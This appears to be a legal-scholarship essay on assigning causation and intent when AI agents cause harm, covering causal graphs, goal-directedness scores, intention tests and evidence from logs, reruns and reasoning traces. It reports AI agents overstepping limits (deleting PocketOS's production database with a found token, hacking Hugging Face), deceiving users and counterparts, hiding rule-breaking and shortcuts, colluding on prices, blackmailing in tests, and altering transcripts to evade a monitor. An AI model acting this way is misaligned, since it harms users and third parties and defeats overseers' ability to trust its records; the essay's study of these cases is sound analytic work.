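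Someone still has to decide what counts as normal, and Halpern concedes that a modeller could defeat any causal claim by ranking what actually happened as more normal than the alternative. Two experts could read the same server logs and reach opposite conclusions, one treating the agent's login as routine and the other treating it as abnormal, like Bob's malicious cigarette. Halpern accepts that this freedom makes any particular model harder to defend, though the law supplies some of the norms, such as safety standards and the conduct of a reasonable person. A model at least shows where the experts disagree, but the mathematics cannot determine which of them is right.

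Mukherjee and Chang draw a causal graph for use in court. Its points are people, organisations and AI agents, and each arrow has a type, such as "control prompt", and a weight of heavy, moderate or light. In their hypothetical CreatorBot example, the developer's arrow is heavy because the developer rewarded fast data collection over legal compliance, had test reports that warned of infringement, and installed only a simple blocklist. The user who innocently asked for a market report gets a light arrow, but a user who told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions would get a heavy one.

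These weights measure fault more than causation because they depend on goals, foresight and precautions. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that their framework does not address factual cause. The innocent user's request was as necessary for the copying as the developer's design. The graph is useful for organising evidence against several defendants, but a heavy arrow does not prove that the harm would not otherwise have happened.

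### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder describes the incident in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in a test environment, it ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

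To do so, it needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and included the backups in the same volume. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy, and the next morning rental firms had no record of the bookings of customers who were at the counter.

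Railway gave its own account in Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It later recovered all the data. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both companies had an interest in who took the blame, and Crane had already contacted lawyers. Their accounts agree on the main contributions:

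| Contributor | Contribution | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Kept a powerful token in a file the agent could read | No deletion, unless the agent found another token |
| Cursor and Anthropic | Supplied an agent that deleted a volume nobody had asked it to delete | No deletion |
| Railway | Let the token delete the volume at once, with no confirmation | No deletion, or one that PocketOS could undo |

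Which of these counts as a cause depends partly on how we define the loss. Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but deletion commands sent directly by programs took effect immediately. With the same delay, the agent would still have deleted the database, but PocketOS could have restored it before the weekend. The missing delay was therefore a cause of the disruption but not of the deletion. Railway has since added the delay for those commands.

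The agent's choice should not protect Railway. A delay before deletion guards against mistakes, whether a person or a program makes them. PocketOS would have a better argument if a rental firm sued it for leaving the token in a file. If PocketOS reasonably believed that the token only managed domains, the risk it ran was that someone would tamper with those domains, and losing a database is arguably a different kind of harm. A judge who described the risk as "misuse of a token" would disagree.

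### How people assign causation

Juries decide many questions of causation, so it matters how people without legal training see these cases. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Everyone read a story in which hacked bank accounts led to large losses, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and how far it could foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution.

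The table gives the average causality ratings from the first three studies. The effect size is the average gap between the two ratings divided by how much that gap varied from person to person; 0.5 is usually considered medium and 0.8 large.

| Study | Story | Human | AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 42.2 | 80.4 | 0.78 |
| 2 | User orders the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | 0.52 |
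| 2 | User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 | AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 | 0.58 |
| 3 | AI orders the hacking, human does it | 83.1 | 56.6 | 0.67 |
| 3 | AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 92.2 | 25.3 | About 1.8 |

(The paper prints −0.28 for the last effect, which does not fit its own test statistic. The figure here is calculated from that statistic.)

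Carro and Lagnado attribute the pattern largely to autonomy, but their results suggest that people responded at least as much to the user's innocence as to the AI's freedom. When the AI chooses the hacking instead of the user ordering it, the AI gains discretion and the user also becomes innocent. When the AI chose the goal as well, its discretion grew again while the user stayed innocent, and the user's rating hardly changed.

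Participants had trouble even with but-for causation, the easier half of the causation question. In the first study, the hacking followed directly from the user's request, so a lawyer would put the likelihood of the losses without the user at or near zero. Participants put it at 38 out of 100 on average.

The fourth study added a developer who had either ignored worrying test results or skipped the tests. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user and the developer as similarly causal. When the AI chose to hack, they rated the developer about as causal as the AI. The user's rating fell significantly compared with the second study, while the AI's barely changed. A user's lawyer would therefore have reason to present evidence about the developer's conduct.

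In the fifth study, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the means, the user's average causality rating was 25.0, compared with 50.9 when the story described a single system, although the user did the same thing in both stories.

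## Measuring discretion and goal-directedness

Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments had to judge from only a few lines of story how far an AI had acted on its own. Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people want, have proposed definitions of agency, goal-directedness and intention that are precise enough to calculate with, which legal concepts rarely are.

### Whether a system would have acted differently

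*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers reacted differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

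They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time, and the floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way on a quarter of its moves. An experimenter moves the cheese so it is usually on the left and gives the mouse time to learn this. If the mouse starts going left, it passes the first part of the test. The experimenter then makes the mouse's moves irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse stops responding to where the cheese is, it had been moving to get the cheese.

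A thermostat fails this test because it would go on switching the heater on in cold weather even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with its design process* as an agent. They take the same view of most programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), because the training process adapts to changes but the finished program usually doesn't.

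The test also works on the trading programs in *Coscia* and on the AI agent in the price-list example:

| System | Suppose that | Who or what adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The heater starts to cool the room | The designers |
| Coscia's trading programs | Other traders stop reacting to large orders | Coscia, who asks Park for new programs |
| AI agent looking for the price list | The login page no longer leads to the prices | The agent, in the middle of the job |

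Coscia's programs would have kept placing decoys even if they fooled nobody. The reason for the decoys was Coscia's, so it made sense for the court to infer his intent from the code. A language model's weights, like a finished program's code, are normally fixed while it works, but the model takes in new information about its situation and can change its plan without anyone redesigning it. Some of the reasons for its actions therefore arise during the job, after the last human choice.

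An agent in this sense can still be an instrument in law. The wife who passed on the poisoned apple in *Saunders* would surely have kept it from her daughter had she known about the poison. She therefore fits the definition, yet the law treated her as her husband's innocent agent. The definition also does not distinguish between adaptation that a system works out for itself and adaptation that somebody wrote into it. A programmer could write a script that tries the rival's server if the catalogue is out of date. The script would adapt to the state of the catalogue, but the programmer would have chosen both routes.

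Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which facts go into the model. If the model omits a real decision, the method labels that decision's immediate effects as decisions. In a lawsuit, an expert who left the employee's choices out of the model would find a decision-maker further down the causal chain.

### A score for goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test has only two possible results. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in saying a system has a goal when this helps us predict its behaviour. Their score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, measures how much it helps:

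MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π^maxent(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

In this formula, π is the system's actual behaviour and U is the goal we suspect it of having. D is each decision, Pa_D is what the system could observe before making it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The remaining term, π^maxent, is a model of a system that achieves U to a certain degree and is otherwise as random as possible. E_π means an average over what the system actually does. The calculation goes as follows:

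1. Build a model of this kind for every degree of success the system could have.
2. Find the one that best predicts the system's decisions.
3. Subtract the accuracy of a blind guess among the options.

If a system chooses between two options, one of which is always better for the goal, and picks the better one with probability p, it scores 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

| Behaviour | Bits | Natural-log units |
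|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better option | 1 | 0.69 |
| Picks it 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Picks it 80% of the time | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Picks at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the worse option | 1 | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues calculate the 100% and 80% cases for a mouse that moves towards or away from some cheese, getting 0.69 and 0.19 in natural-log units. The 90% figure follows from the same formula.

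The last row is correct because an agent that always picks the worse option is as predictable as one that always picks the better one, and neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the agent that picks the worse option a negative score. A court would have to require this, because otherwise an agent that never enters the rival's server would count as just as "goal-directed" towards break-ins as one that always does.

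Scores add up over decisions, so a simple device that makes many decisions can outscore an AI agent that makes few. A thermostat that checks the temperature once a minute and always makes the better of its two choices scores 1,440 bits in a day. An AI agent that takes 20 steps and finds the best of 1,000 possible actions each time scores about 199 bits. Dividing each score by its maximum removes this effect, but then both score 100%, even though the thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test.

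The choice of goal matters even more. Suppose an agent fetches the rival's prices many times. Half the time there is an up-to-date catalogue, and the agent uses it. The other half the catalogue is old, and the agent logs in to the rival's server. The formula gives three different scores for this one pattern of behaviour:

| Goal assumed | Score per job | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the server | 0 bits | The agent enters half the time, and this goal does not help predict when |
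| Get current prices | 0.5 bits | The goal predicts the logins, but not the use of the catalogue, since either route would work then |
| Get current prices and log in only if necessary | 1 bit | The goal predicts every choice |

The score of zero is awkward, because this agent breaks into a server on every second job and does so for a reason. MacDermott and colleagues explain that an agent may want an intermediate step only in some circumstances, so it may not appear to be aiming at that step. They also prove that if the agent's choices can affect the goal only through the step, the agent scores at least as high for the step as for the goal. If the prices were never in a catalogue, the agent would score as high for entering the server as for getting the list. Whether there was another source also mattered to the employee's guilt in Version 3.

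MacDermott and colleagues tested the score only in a small simulated world, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which a program had to reach a corner without being blown over a cliff. When the program moved at random a tenth of the time, it scored 2.4 in natural-log units for the goal its designers had set, but 26.1 for whichever goal best fitted what it did. A program that played perfectly scored 37.8 when the target was one square wide and 16.8 when it was three, because more ways of playing would reach the wider target by luck. This fits ordinary reasoning about intent, in which hitting a large target is weak evidence of where someone was aiming.

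The score has other limits that would matter in court. Any program with fixed responses counts as perfectly goal-directed towards doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces reveals little. Two almost identical programs can get very different scores if an early choice takes them into different situations. An expert could not calculate the score from server logs alone, because the method requires running alternative behaviour in the same environment.

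### A test for intention

Definitions of intention avoid the awkward zero by looking at why an agent took a particular step. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner propose a counterfactual test. Roughly, a person intends a result of an action if they would not have taken the action had it made no difference to that result. To work out what the person would have done instead, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that people choose whatever has the best expected outcome by their own standards.

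Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine the test so that an agent intends a result if some other action would have been just as good, had it also been guaranteed to bring about that result. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knows it will burn.

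This definition matches *purpose* in the Model Penal Code but leaves out *knowledge*. Ward and colleagues say they are defining what lawyers call direct intent, and that indirect intent also includes side effects a person is almost certain will occur. A court could still convict Bob of knowingly destroying the car.

Means count as intended under the test. A robot that has to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if it already had them. The agent's beliefs matter too. In another of their examples, Louis sets out to kill his uncle, gets so nervous that he loses control of his car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend this death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

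Ward and colleagues also correct a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's fuller definition, under which an agent can intend something it has no power over. Their example is a recommendation program that profits whenever a user keeps watching, even if the user has fallen asleep with the app on. The program cannot make anyone fall asleep, but under the earlier definition it intends the user to be asleep with the app on, because that is the best outcome available. Ward and colleagues avoid this by separating the circumstances in which the program's choice makes a difference from those in which it doesn't.

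### The agent's intention and the employee's

Version 3, where the employee gives only the goal and the agent finds a leaked password, requires running the test separately for the employee and the agent.

An investigator could put the current price list in the agent's folder and run the job again. If the agent no longer uses the password, it had logged in to get the list. The investigator could then remove the list and give the agent a session already open on the rival's server. If the agent still doesn't use the password, it had also intended to get inside the server, as a means of getting the list. The login might also lock out the password's owner. That lockout is a side effect, because the agent would have logged in even if the owner was going to be locked out anyway.

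The employee's action was sending the message. They would not have sent it if the list had already been on its way, so they intended to get the list. Whether they also intended the break-in depends on how they thought the agent would do the job. An employee who assumed that the prices were in a catalogue did not intend the break-in, because they saw no connection between a break-in and the list and would have sent the message even if a break-in was going to happen anyway. If the employee knew that the server was the only source, a break-in that was already going to happen would have made the message unnecessary, so they did intend it.

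In this technical sense, the agent can intend the break-in when the employee does not. They share the goal, but only the agent chose the means, and the mathematics gives no basis for attributing the agent's intention to the employee.

The test is harsher than the law on some employees. Suppose an employee thinks the catalogue will probably be enough, sees a one-in-ten chance that the agent will have to break in, and wants the list either way. Taken literally, the test counts a break-in as intended if it happens, because the employee was then relying on it to get the list. An American court would more likely call this recklessness, since the employee foresaw the risk of a break-in but had not decided on one.

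Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a separate measure, *degree of blameworthiness*, which is closer to recklessness and negligence. It compares what a person did with each alternative:

(reduction in the probability of harm) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

N must be larger than any of the costs, and a larger N gives cost less weight as an excuse. The person's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value calculated for any alternative.

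Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent will break in. Adding a sentence that tells it not to log in anywhere would take almost no time and reduce the chance to 1%, which gives 0.04. Doing the research by hand would remove the risk but take eight hours. If N is ten hours, that gives 0.05 × 2/10 = 0.01. The employee's degree of blameworthiness for leaving out the sentence is therefore 0.04, the larger of the two values. A judge would still have to choose N and decide whether 0.04 is enough to matter. But unlike MEG, which describes only the machine, this number concerns a person's choice and the precautions they could have taken, which are the basis for legal fault.

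### Trying the test on real systems

An AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version of the test. An experimenter fixes a result in advance and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. They tried this on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, the model recommended the aspirin. By this test, the change shows that the model's first answer was intended to get the user an ambulance.

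The same method can go badly wrong. GPT-4 agreed to translate French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user, but more likely the added sentence drew attention to what the instructions were for. Similarly, in the experiment on Version 3, an agent that finds an open session on a rival's server might stop because the session looks suspicious, and an investigator could mistake this for evidence that it had only wanted to get inside.

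Ward and colleagues also apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers later put the coin in front of the trained program, the program still carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change course. The score a developer chooses for training can therefore be weak evidence of what the program learned to pursue, even when it shows what the developer wanted.

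Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes measures of agency and intention to help investigators determine who was responsible after an autonomous system has caused unintended harm. Investigators would compare the system's decisions with those in counterfactual versions of the same events. A court would still have to consider the people involved, since a score for the system's intention leaves them out, as Ward and colleagues' test does.

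### What language models do with a goal

Tom Everitt and colleagues made one of the first systematic attempts to measure the goal-directedness of language models, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They defined it as how far a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal. An agent that can search twenty catalogues but gives up after two is capable but not very goal-directed. To separate capability from goal-directedness, they tested each model on smaller subtasks, used the results to estimate what it could achieve on the whole task, and compared that estimate with its actual performance.

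The tasks required models to gather information, apply mental effort and carry out plans. Most of the models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks but differed from its raw performance, and motivational prompts affected it only moderately. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the individual scores are weak evidence about today's agents, but it is still useful to distinguish what a model can do from how fully it uses that ability.

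Gervais and Nay ran two newer experiments to support their theory of attributed intent. In the first, an agent had to build a small web service with a login system. They sabotaged the job with missing software, denied permissions, network port conflicts and corrupted settings. They ran 50 trials, varying the order and severity of the failures.

The agent never swapped its goal for a different one, even when it gave up, and it almost never repeated a failed command unchanged. Surprisingly, it finished more often when it faced all four problems at once than when the obstacles were mild. Gervais and Nay think that mild obstacles encouraged small workarounds, while severe ones forced the agent to abandon its approach, for example by switching to another programming language. If that holds more widely, a user who blocks the usual ways of reaching a goal may lead an agent to use means the user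 never considered.

The agent changed its goal in none of the 50 trials, but the true rate could still be about 6%. More importantly, the experiment tested whether the agent kept to the user's goal, which no one disputes in Version 3. An experiment closer to Version 3 would have blocked the honest route, made a stolen password available, and counted how often the agent used it.

The second experiment is more relevant because it shows agents choosing means. Two agents, one for the buyer and one for the seller, negotiated a software licence 100 times. Their instructions contained aims such as cutting costs or protecting intellectual property, but no contract templates or negotiating tactics. The agents invented their own terms. They also consistently misled each other without being told to, for example by making up limits on their budgets.

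A company that reads this result and then sends an agent to negotiate will find it harder to claim that it did not know the agent might lie. Gervais and Nay also note that a principal is generally bound by misrepresentations an agent makes within its authority. That rule applies to human agents, and a court would have to decide whether to extend it to software.

All 100 negotiations ended in agreement, most within half the permitted rounds. Gervais and Nay see this as a sign of structured, strategic behaviour. It could equally show a weakness, because a good negotiator sometimes walks away. An agent that always signs may be trying to reach a deal more than to get the best terms for the person it represents.

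Gervais and Nay accept that controlled experiments on selected behaviour do not represent every system. When describing their results, they do not name the model they tested or give its completion rates. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed, ran and first evaluated the experiments with little human steering. They treat this as a further illustration of how much agents can do on their own, but it is also a reason for someone else to repeat the work before a court relies on it.

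### Grading the system or the person

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, want a single figure that could guide oversight. In their Functional Intentionality Test, or FIT, evaluators give a system between 0 and 4 points on each of five dimensions:

- **Purpose:** it works towards a stable objective.
- **Foresight:** it anticipates the consequences of its actions.
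- **Volition:** it starts things without being prompted.
- **Temporal commitment:** it sticks to a plan over time and through interruptions.
- **Coherence:** its steps fit together and fit its explanations.

The overall score is the average, (P + F + V + T + C) / 5. Level 0 covers scores below 1.0, and Levels 1 to 4 start at 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a system that drafts and revises commercial contracts for a lawyer, score it at roughly 3.0, and suggest that the lawyer should have to approve important clauses. They think developers should adjust a system's level to the risk, for instance by shortening its memory to reduce its temporal commitment.

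They call FIT "a measurement proposal, not a validated benchmark". They have not yet tested it across fields or established whether evaluators would agree, and they warn that systems might behave differently when someone is scoring them.

The average also hides differences in volition, which matters most here because it is the dimension closest to discretion. A program that scores 0 on volition and 4 on everything else averages 3.2 and reaches Level 3. So does one that scores 4 on volition and 3 on everything else, although the first never acts unprompted and the second constantly does. A one-point disagreement on a single dimension can also move a system from 2.8 to 3.0, and so from Level 2 to Level 3. That is tolerable if the result is an extra approval step, but it would be hard to defend if someone's conviction depended on it.

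In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng and colleagues grade the person's role instead. Like the SAE scale for cars, their levels run from close human direction to almost none. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, since a developer can make a very able agent ask permission for everything. The right-hand column applies their levels to the price-list job:

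| Level | Person's role | What the records might show about a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who directs the work | The employee told the agent to log in |
| 2 | Collaborator, who shares the planning and the work | The employee helped to plan the login |
| 3 | Consultant, whom the agent asks for advice and preferences | The agent asked how important it was to have current prices |
| 4 | Approver, who agrees to certain steps | The employee approved the login, or the agent never asked |
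| 5 | Observer, who can watch and intervene | The employee saw the login and let it continue, or was not watching |

This scale is more useful to a court than FIT because it shows where to look for evidence about the person. An employee who approved the login at Level 4, knowing that the password was stolen, is in much the same position as the one in Version 2. But the level is not enough by itself, because two employees at Level 5 may have the same role while one watches the break-in and the other is asleep. An observer of an agent that can only file expense claims has also delegated far less than an observer of one with a web browser.

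### Whether a score could mark a legal threshold

None of these measures could serve as a legislative cut-off above which the law would no longer treat software as its user's instrument.

One reason is that they measure different things, and a system can be high on one and low on another:

| System | Capability | Goal-directedness | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Low | High | Almost none |
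| AlphaGo | Very high, at Go | High | Wide on the board, none elsewhere |
| An able AI agent that gives up after two searches | High | Low | Wide |
| A clumsy AI agent that never gives up | Low | High | Wide |

The last agent may be more dangerous to the rival than the one above it, because it will keep trying different ways in. A rule based on goal-directedness would cover that agent, unlike a rule based on capability, but it would also cover the thermostat.

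Discretion itself seems a better candidate, and it can be measured by counting the agent's options. If an agent could try to get the price list in 1,000 ways, 200 of which involve entering the rival's systems, a script that can follow only one route has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of discretion, while an agent free to use all 1,000 has about 10 bits. If the employee rules out the rival's systems, as in Version 4, 800 ways remain, or about 9.6 bits. The order removes every route that would be a crime but hardly changes the measure. Two users can therefore give an agent the same amount of discretion and authorise completely different things.

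Mukherjee and Chang suggest a more modest use for such measures, as evidence about the people behind a system. They would look at its goal-directedness, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. The safety features are the most convincing evidence, because people choose them. Goal-directedness is the weakest, because the score depends on which goal an expert assumes, and experts for the plaintiff and the defendant would assume different goals.

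Developers could provide a simpler and more useful measure by recording how often an agent uses unauthorised means when the honest route is blocked. An expert could calculate this rate without a theory of agency, and it would bear directly on whether a user who had read it was reckless.

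## Evidence of why an agent acted

A rate of unauthorised access describes how an agent tends to behave. A court also has to explain a specific login and decide what it shows about people who never accessed the rival's server themselves. Five kinds of evidence could help. The table applies them to Version 3, where the employee gave only the goal and the agent found a leaked password.

| Evidence | About the user | About the developer | About the agent |
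|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and permissions | What the user asked for and allowed | What default instructions and limits it supplied | Which limits it had received |
| Action log | Whether the user watched or approved the login | Whether its safeguards raised an alarm | What it tried, and in what order |
| Reasoning trace | Little, unless the user read it at the time | Whether it had seen similar traces before | The reasons it wrote down |
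| Reruns with one fact changed | Whether a different instruction would have prevented the login | How easily testing would have exposed the habit | Which facts its choice depended on |
| Readings of internal activity | Almost nothing | What it could have detected | Information it did not write down |

### Instructions, permissions and logs

The instructions are the best evidence of the user's intent because the user wrote them before anything went wrong. In *Coscia*, the program's rules revealed the trader's intent. The employee's message in Version 3 contains no such rule, but it is only part of the text the agent received. Developers and deployers usually place default instructions ahead of the user's message, and the user may never see them. If those instructions told the agent to keep going until it had finished the job, some of the pressure to break in came from the company.

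Permissions show what an agent was able to do, which may be more than anyone wanted. PocketOS had given its coding agent access to a file containing a powerful token, but nobody there wanted it to delete the database. A user's permission also doesn't establish that a website's owner agreed. The lower court in the Amazon case drew that distinction, as the National Law Review reported, before the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction.

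The rival's server may record only a successful login. The agent's log would show whether it checked the catalogue first or went straight to a site that publishes leaked passwords. It might also show that the employee had the job open on screen when the agent found the password, and let the agent continue. But the order of events doesn't show why the agent acted as it did. An agent that starts with the catalogue may prefer lawful routes, or may have found the catalogue first.

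### What reasoning traces add

A *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes while working out what to do. Two agents might use the same leaked password. One might first write that the password seems to belong to a public demonstration account, and the other that it belongs to a stranger but the deadline is close. Only the second trace suggests that the agent recognised the access was unauthorised, and neither trace is evidence of what the employee knew.

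A trace can still help a user who gave the right order. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a Google model that received an unexpected response from one of its tools. In its trace, the model recognised an explicit rule in its instructions and a safe way to obey it. It broke the rule anyway, hid this from the user, and reasoned about hiding it. In Version 4, a trace like this would support the employee's claim to have forbidden the break-in, but it would count against a developer that had already seen several similar traces.

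Traces can also help distinguish lies from mistakes. In May 2026, New York University's Program on Corporate Compliance and Enforcement published a study of AI agents in commercial simulations. Nair (2026) reports in *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?* that the agents misrepresented product defects, made up company policies and coordinated prices, although no human had told them to deceive anyone. Nair reads their traces as evidence of "internal intent". An agent that denies a defect may have misread a file, but not if the defect appears in its trace just before the denial. Even then, the intent is the agent's, and a prosecutor must still show that a person shared it.

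*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) turns this comparison into a procedure. Its agents run competing vending businesses and email one another. One language model picks out the checkable claims in each email, such as prices or stock. Another reads the sender's reasoning from just before the email and looks for a plan to mislead or a knowing falsehood that the email doesn't reveal. In one example, an agent proposed to a competitor that they both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The agent's reasoning trace listed contacting the competitor about pricing alongside an ordinary supply order, so the proposal was deliberate.

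### How far to trust a trace

A reasoning trace is useful only if it reflects the model's actual reasons. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to exam questions. When a model changed its answer to match a hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Developers have since replaced both models, but there is newer evidence that training can make traces reveal less of a model's reasons.

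Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while the language associated with shortcuts fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate.

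The run was small and did not produce a model that Google released, but the figures show how much the value of an omission as evidence can change. An investigator might start by thinking there is a 50% chance that a model took a shortcut, then read a trace that doesn't mention one. If the model leaves out 11.2% of its shortcuts and never reports one it didn't take, the chance falls to about 10%. If it leaves out 36.4%, the chance falls only to about 27%. A trace that mentions using a stranger's password is therefore better evidence than a trace that omits it.

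Newer models may leave more of their reasoning out of what they write. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Press reports relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) say that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets a model do some of its thinking outside the usual sequence of steps.

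An agent may also tamper with the record. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, as Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable*. The agents believed that a scoring program would read these transcripts, and had researched how to "spoof, edit, or delete" them. METR found that they had altered about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

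The same investigation also produced evidence about the developer. OpenAI said that its current monitoring system, which reads written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The system was not running at the time. A victim could use that statement to argue that the lack of monitoring contributed to the break-in, whatever the agents' reasons were.

### Running the job again

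An investigator who doubts a trace can repeat the job with one fact changed, as in Ward and colleagues' test for intention. For the price list, this would take three steps:

1. Restore the same version of the model, with the same default instructions, tools and settings. Copy the relevant websites, including the page with the leaked password, and build a dummy of the rival's server.
2. Give the agent the employee's original message 100 times and count the logins. The results will vary, because language models normally choose their words partly at random.
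3. Add a sentence telling the agent to stay within authorised systems, change nothing else, and run the job another 100 times.

The table gives invented results. The third column is a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the count.

| Message | Logins in 100 reruns | Plausible true rate | Chance of at least one login in five trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 40 | 30% to 50% | 92% |
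| Goal and the added sentence | 2 | 0.2% to 7% | 10% |

If the agent breaks in on 40% of runs, the developer would very probably have seen a break-in by trying five jobs like this one, so it can hardly call the behaviour unforeseeable. The 40% rate is much weaker evidence that the employee was reckless, because an expert's later measurement doesn't show what the employee believed beforehand. The rate would matter a good deal for negligence if users of this agent commonly knew about the problem.

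Jurors may not distinguish between these questions. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Showing jurors a figure of 40% would make that more likely.

The reruns also support the employee's case on intent. In 60 of the first 100, the agent received the same message and did not use the password. The message therefore did not reliably lead the agent to break in, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that it was a coded order to do so.

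The results are much clearer on the omission, because they measure how often the agent would have obeyed. Only 2 runs in 100 ended in a login despite the sentence, so the sentence would have prevented at least 38 of the 40 original logins, or 95%. Allowing for chance, the figure could be as low as about 80%, which is still well above the "more likely than not" standard of a civil claim.

That proves causation but not carelessness, because a reasonable employee might never have thought of adding the sentence, just as people don't tell a human researcher not to commit burglary. The developer could have put it in the default instructions once for every customer, so the same result is arguably stronger evidence against the developer. In Version 4, where the employee did include such an order, the low rate is a good defence, because someone who tried the agent five times with the order in place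 would have had only a 10% chance of seeing it fail.

In one such experiment, reported in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a language model set prices in a simulated market. The experiment measured profit gain, which is conventionally 0 under ordinary competition and 1 under monopoly. When prompted to maximise profit, the model had an average gain of 0.202, with a spread of 0.160. When also prompted to avoid collusion, it had an average of 0.000, with a spread of 0.041. Adding a few words to the prompt removed the effect, but the spread under the first prompt is wide enough that a single run might have shown almost no collusion.

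DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, summarises tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but did not stop it, while removing the threats to the models and their conflicting goals from the scenario did. An investigator therefore has to recreate the pressures of the original job as well as the wording of its instructions.

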